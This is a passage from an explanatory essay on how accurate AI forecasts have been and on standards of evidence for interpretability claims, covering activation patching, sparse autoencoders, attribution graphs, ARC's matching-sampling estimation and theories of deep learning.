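| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.08 | −0.47 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.01 | −0.23 |
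| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −0.28 | −0.81 |
| Americans calling technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +0.51 | −0.14 |

Every forecast was within a factor of ten of the outcome, but so was every prediction of no change. The forecasters' errors were clearly smaller than those of the no-change predictions on four of the five tests and on revenue, barely smaller on SWE-bench, and larger on public concern.

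Extrapolation would have underestimated revenue even with an accurate starting figure. The forecast's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI's corrected one is $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected figure, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. In three categories with a clear result, the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised its rating in all three. The mean squared error of these forecasts was slightly worse than that of answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

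In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. Being right about 2025 was therefore almost no evidence for either long-range view. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about what those scores mean for real work.

The same people can give very different long-range forecasts depending on how they are asked. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly in a survey, they gave a median of 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to reject the model's conclusion even though they had supplied some of its inputs.

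Published track records help readers judge a forecaster only if they know how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predictions were surprising, but poor if they were safe.

### Do official rules require accurate forecasts?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code sets no standard for how accurate the estimates must be.

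OpenAI's 2023 safety framework also listed forecasting among its aims. It defined levels of dangerous capability, but not how accurate forecasts of those levels had to be. A standard that allowed time-horizon forecasts to be off by a factor of ten would be of limited use to a company that needs safeguards ready by a certain date, because the predicted date could be wrong by about 10 months if horizons double every 89 days, and by more than 21 months if they double every 196.5 days.

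## What level of agreement should an interpretability claim reach?

Interpretability researchers want to explain how a trained neural network produces its answers, whereas a forecast can be useful without explaining anything. A typical claim is that a small group of components, called a circuit, performs most of the computation for some task. The claim is faithful to the extent that the network performs the computation it describes. Similarity between the circuit's answers and the whole network's is evidence of faithfulness only if a wrong account of the computation would probably have produced a worse match.

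### Changing one component at a time

As a network processes text, each component produces a list of numbers called its activation. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how much the answer changes. This shows whether the component affects the answer, which a correlation could not show.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information between words. To test the circuit, they replaced the other heads' activations with averages from similar prompts. The intact model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. With the replacements,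 the gap was 3.10, or 87% as large. The scores are on a natural logarithmic scale, so these gaps correspond to odds of about 35 to 1 and 22 to 1 in favour of the right name.

Errors on different prompts can cancel, as they can in the average bias of an air-pollution model, so a circuit could score 100% and be wrong about every prompt. The score also depends on what replaces the missing activations, which could be zeros, averages or values from another prompt. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor choices like this strongly affected the scores of published circuits.

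The effect of removing a component can also understate the component's normal role, so a small effect doesn't show that it was idle. When Wang's team disabled the heads that copy the name into the answer, other heads took over part of the job.

### Attribution patching

Measuring the effect of 10,000 components takes 10,000 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is the calculation that finds slopes during training:

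estimated change = (new activation − old activation) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes with the activation in the original run. For an activation with many numbers, researchers do this for each number and add the results. The formula treats the network as a straight line between the two activations, which works well for small changes but can fail badly for large ones. Take an output that depends on a single activation, a, through the common S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−a)):

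| Change in a | Measured change in output | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

In the second row, the curve is nearly flat at the start, so the estimate is 34 times too small. The slope at 6 is not enough to detect this error, so attribution patching is an uncontrolled approximation without a bound on how much the curve can bend. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points along the way gives −1.005, which is 1% off, but this needs more passes.

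The linear estimate can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through later components, for a total effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −3, the estimated total is zero and the component looks irrelevant. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that attribution patching missed important components both because of flat regions in attention and because direct and indirect effects cancelled, and they proposed corrections for each problem.

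Researchers often check the estimates by computing their rank correlation with measured effects, which is 1 when both put the components in the same order. It would still be 1 if every estimate were ten times too small. It can also be high when the estimates misplace the most important component. If they rank that component last out of 1,000 and put the others in the right order, the rank correlation is 0.994.

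Researchers choosing which components to examine next need to know how many of the components with the largest measured effects also rank near the top by estimated effect. Those who want to say how much a component matters also need to know how large the errors are. Even perfect estimates would only reproduce the results of patching, which may itself understate a component's role.

### What "95% of the loss recovered" can hide

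A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will have a meaning people can recognise. To see how much information survives, they put the rewritten activation back into the original model and measure the model's loss:

loss recovered = (loss with activation deleted − loss with rewritten activation) / (loss with activation deleted − original loss)

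Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and deleting the activation raises it to 12. Recovering 95% of the loss sounds nearly perfect, but it leaves the model with a loss of 2.5. In the earlier example of a scaling law, a model with a loss of 2.5 had used only a hundredth as much compute as one with a loss of 2.0. The same law gives these figures:

| Loss recovered | Resulting loss | Compute an ordinary model would need for that loss |
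|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.01 | 88% of the original |
| 99% | 2.1 | 30% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.07% |

The percentages look high because the comparison is with a broken model. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 possible pieces of text would have a loss of 10.8, so a loss of 12 is worse than chance. Replacing the activation with its average might raise the loss only to 7. Against that baseline, the same autoencoder would recover 90% of the loss instead of 95%.

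In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced those activations, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Readers can learn much more about what the autoencoder missed from this figure than from a percentage of loss recovered.

Average loss can also hide the fact that a model has completely lost one ability. If 1% of the text requires arithmetic, and the autoencoder raises the loss on that text from 2 to 12 while leaving the rest unchanged, the average rises only to 2.1. The autoencoder still recovers 99% of the loss, but the model can no longer do arithmetic. Anyone who claims that an explanation covers a particular ability therefore has to test that ability separately.

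### Random circuits and random networks

A proposed circuit should do better than a random one of the same size, but this is often an easy test. Suppose that three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are essential to a task and the rest do nothing. A random set of 26 heads contains all three only 0.5% of the time, so a circuit made of the three essential heads and 23 useless ones would beat nearly every random circuit of that size. Somebody could mistake this result for evidence about all 26 heads. A better test would keep the three essential heads and replace the other 23 at random. If the score stays the same, the circuit's original score doesn't support the claims about those 23.

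Trivial explanations can reach high agreement too. If a network flags 1% of messages as dangerous, the explanation "it never flags anything" agrees with it on 99% of messages. Researchers should therefore report separately how often an explanation is right about the messages the network flags.

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights. The resulting features were about as interpretable as features from trained models by a common automatic measure, in which another language model tries to describe each feature. A feature that people or models can describe may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

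Two large benchmarks from the same year also give reasons for caution. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits used attribution patching or learned which components to switch off. In a separate test of whether methods could find where a network stores a particular variable, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's ordinary neurons. SAEBench tested more than 200 autoencoders in eight ways. Better scores on the usual measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, did not reliably lead to better results in practical uses.

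### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers developed attribution graphs to trace the steps behind a single answer. They replaced part of a language model with a more interpretable substitute built from features, then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another. On a varied set of prompts, the best substitute for a small research model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original about half the time. This is far better than chance, given tens of thousands of options, but the substitute clearly left out a lot.

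To study one prompt, Anthropic added corrections that made the substitute model's output identical to the original model's. This match is no evidence for the graph, because the corrections would produce it whatever the features were.

The stronger evidence came from interventions in the original model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas internally before outputting Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the output changed to Sacramento. The graph had predicted this change, and a wrong account of the intermediate step would probably have failed the test. But Anthropic reported getting satisfying insight from its graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so its published examples are better evidence that the method can work than that it usually works.

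### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposes a standard based on random sampling instead of a fixed percentage. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that someone who fully understands a network should be able to estimate its average output at least as accurately as someone who runs it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. ARC believes this "matching sampling principle" holds for every kind of network but has not proved it.

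In the simplest version, an estimator receives the network's parameters, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance, ε. Its error must satisfy:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. The estimator may take as long as those runs would, up to a constant factor. For example, if a network answers 0 or 1 about equally often, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 runs and has a typical error of 0.005. The estimator has to match that error or beat it in about the same time.

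ARC's estimator must also deduce its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this requirement, but gives an example. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs, all of which produce 1. Somebody relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. ARC's estimator should count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect 1 from them too.

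The simple version has a loophole. The explanation could just state the average, and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes this by giving the network an additional input, c, the context, and testing the estimator on contexts chosen at random:

average over c of (estimate for c − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance for c

The explanation cannot depend on the context c, and its length can be at most a constant multiple of the number of parameters. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list, so the explanation has to describe something that helps with all of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average because a context could encode a computer program, and no fixed explanation could be expected to cover the hardest possible program.

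Some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation beyond chance. In one of ARC's examples, only the first 10 bits of the input matter, and the network happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation should specify which bits matter, and the estimator should use its time to check the combinations. If it can check only 512, it assumes that the rest are evenly split between 0 and 1, and its typical error is 1.1 percentage points. Sampling 512 random inputs gives a typical error of 2.2 points. If the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, it gets the exact answer, while sampling 1,024 random inputs still gives a typical error of about 1.6 points.

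An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. This algorithm may take about as long as the training. ARC considers doubling the time a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Unlike most interpretability research, ARC's standard doesn't require people to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on this work, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

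### Three one-in-a-million events

ARC wants such estimates because sampling is hopeless for very rare failures, a problem that forecasters of rare behaviours also face. In its illustration, a system counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is:

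10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC says that measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million. This is enough for a rough estimate, since a million runs would show each condition about once. Measuring each probability to within about 10% takes 100 million runs, which is still ten billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

Nearly all of this saving comes from assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by twelve orders of magnitude. If no two of them can occur together, the probability is zero. Measuring each condition separately gives the same results in every case, so it can't show which case holds.

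Even a weak connection between the conditions can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions through a shared cause. Such inputs account for only a thousandth of the cases where each condition holds, yet they raise the probability of a catastrophe to about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Testers would need about 3 billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

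In ARC's example, somebody has established independence from the network's structure, so ARC is not recommending that people simply assume it. ARC also describes a small circuit for which that assumption fails. The circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Treating the two pairs as independent gives a probability of 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because the pairs share x₂. With ten pairs that all share one input, the same method would give an answer 512 times too low.

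The matching sampling inequality would not always catch an error like this. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, sampling with 100,000 runs has a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is off by about 10⁻⁶, which is less than the sampling error, so it passes despite being a trillion times too low. With 100 million runs, the typical error falls to 10⁻⁷ and the estimate fails. ARC treats matching sampling as a minimum for the hardest cases and expects to do much better on trained networks. Still, anyone using the standard for rare catastrophes should also check the log error.

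### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's main result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, with random weights. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

The algorithm tracks the approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer. The basic version uses averages, variances and correlations between pairs of neurons. More detailed versions add higher-order cumulants, which measure relationships among three or four neurons at once. If K is the highest order and n is the number of neurons in each layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width should therefore cut the error by a factor of eight.

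This makes the method a controlled approximation for wide random networks of a fixed depth, though the proof covers only polynomial activation functions. At high accuracy, the best version needs computing time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer, its advantage over sampling at equal cost depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Result against sampling |
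|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Wu and colleagues also found that the method's error stopped shrinking with width when they left out two small adjustments. The correlation between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n in a network of width n, or 1/16 at a width of 256, so its higher powers quickly become negligible and can be dropped. A neuron's correlation with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping the same terms there leaves a large error. The algorithm therefore treats these cases separately and, for odd K, tracks one extra total.

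The gains were largest for rare events. With computing power equal to 5,695 random runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every other method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On real hardware the algorithm is often slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to a lack of optimisation. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm relies on random weights. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular higher-order relationships much more important, and the algorithm would miss them because its approximation leaves them out. The three conditions raised the same problem. ARC hopes that extra information gathered during training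 could help identify these relationships.

ARC has similar methods for some other random problems, including those in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, and in 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one trained layer. It has also started a contest to improve its estimators and promised at least $100,000 in prizes. The deadline is 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The contest also uses random networks, and AIcrowd describes the goal of handling trained ones as "remarkably hard".

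One entry shows why ARC insists on deduction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) runs the same carefully chosen set of inputs through every network. The entrant reports that it scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference on 50 public networks. The inputs are chosen without using the network's weights, so beating random sampling here is not evidence of understanding a particular network.

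### Is there a physics of learning?

ARC wants to explain individual networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* for a general theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages and other broad quantities, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They describe current interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" and hope that learning mechanics can give it firmer foundations.

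One example is the edge of stability. Each training step moves a network's parameters downhill on its loss by an amount proportional to the slope and the learning rate, η. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If ηs is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In this simple theory, the limit of stability is therefore a curvature of 2/η, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.02.

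When researchers train typical networks using all the data at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays near it. This is a much better test than a match within a factor of ten because changing the learning rate should change the curvature by a known amount, and it does. Modeling the loss as a simple valley doesn't explain why training continues there instead of becoming unstable, but later work does by accounting for how the curvature changes.

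Another line of evidence uses hypothetical networks of infinite width. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists treat real networks as noisy, finite versions of infinite ones. This idea, which they call the discretization hypothesis, has not yet been precisely stated or proved. If the output is divided by the square root of the width, each weight hardly moves during training and the network learns no new features, but dividing by the width itself lets the weights move and features develop. Anyone who claims that a real network is close to an infinite one therefore has to specify which limit they mean.

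The second limit has been useful in practice because it shows how to adjust settings such as the learning rate as networks get wider. Developers can then tune a small network and use the same settings for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post, argued that the paper made a good case for some theory of deep learning, but not for a broad or useful one. It said that most of the work had explained known results, and that engineers could have found the rules for adjusting settings by experiment or from much simpler models. It also pointed out that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could not be used to audit one.

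A commenter replied that the theory's failure to explain much about leading language models was informative, because it suggested that the answers lay in the data. The reviewer doubted this, since learning depends on both the data and the way a network learns from it. A few days later, the reviewer partly withdrew the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the work on infinite networks, the reviewer concluded that researchers had built on one another's results and made predictions that held up in practice. But the reviewer still thought that a theory of why networks generalise, or which features they learn, was far from established, and agreed with a commenter that the rules for settings had little to do with safety.

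### Does singular learning theory apply to real networks?

The retraction also prompted a dispute about singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In many networks, different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory studies how this affects Bayesian learning, which gives each region of possible settings a probability based on how well it fits the data and how much room it takes up. With n data points, the main formula is approximately:

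−log(probability of a region) = n × loss + λ × log n + smaller terms

The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every region. The learning coefficient, λ, is lower when there are more ways to change the parameters without affecting the fit. If two solutions fit equally well, the formula therefore favours the one with the lower λ, provided that the "smaller terms" really are smaller.

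A solution with a lower learning coefficient can need a lot of data to become the more probable one, because logarithms grow slowly. Suppose two solutions have learning coefficients of 10 and 20, and the remaining terms favour the second by 100. The first becomes more probable only when 10 × log n exceeds 100, which requires about 22,000 data points. If the remaining terms favour the second by 200, it requires about 485 million.

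One commenter objected that the theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, while generalising means guessing correctly after seeing only a little. A defender replied that physicists and statisticians often use such formulas successfully with finite data, and that Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples where the effects appear without enormous amounts of it. The defender thought that only experiments can show when the approximation is valid.

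The critic then guessed that networks with far more parameters than they need usually already generalise when there is still too little data for the main terms to dominate. If so, the theory's formula would not explain their success. The critic did not accept that only experiments can settle this, because people can also estimate the smaller terms or work out simple cases exactly. Experiments also usually rely on estimates of λ that may not be close to its true value. The critic also claimed to have a probable proof, without the theory's local geometry, that some large networks generalise, but had not finished or published it.

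The defender agreed that the theory does not yet explain why ordinary training generalises. It describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting a single set of parameters. The defender expects the two to be closely related, but nobody has shown this in general.

Neither side's guess about the size of the smaller terms is strong evidence. Researchers could test the formula on networks small enough to calculate the probabilities directly, increasing the amount of data to see when the formula begins to rank the solutions correctly. If that happened only long after the networks had learned to generalise, the formula could be accurate for very large n and still fail to explain why they generalise.
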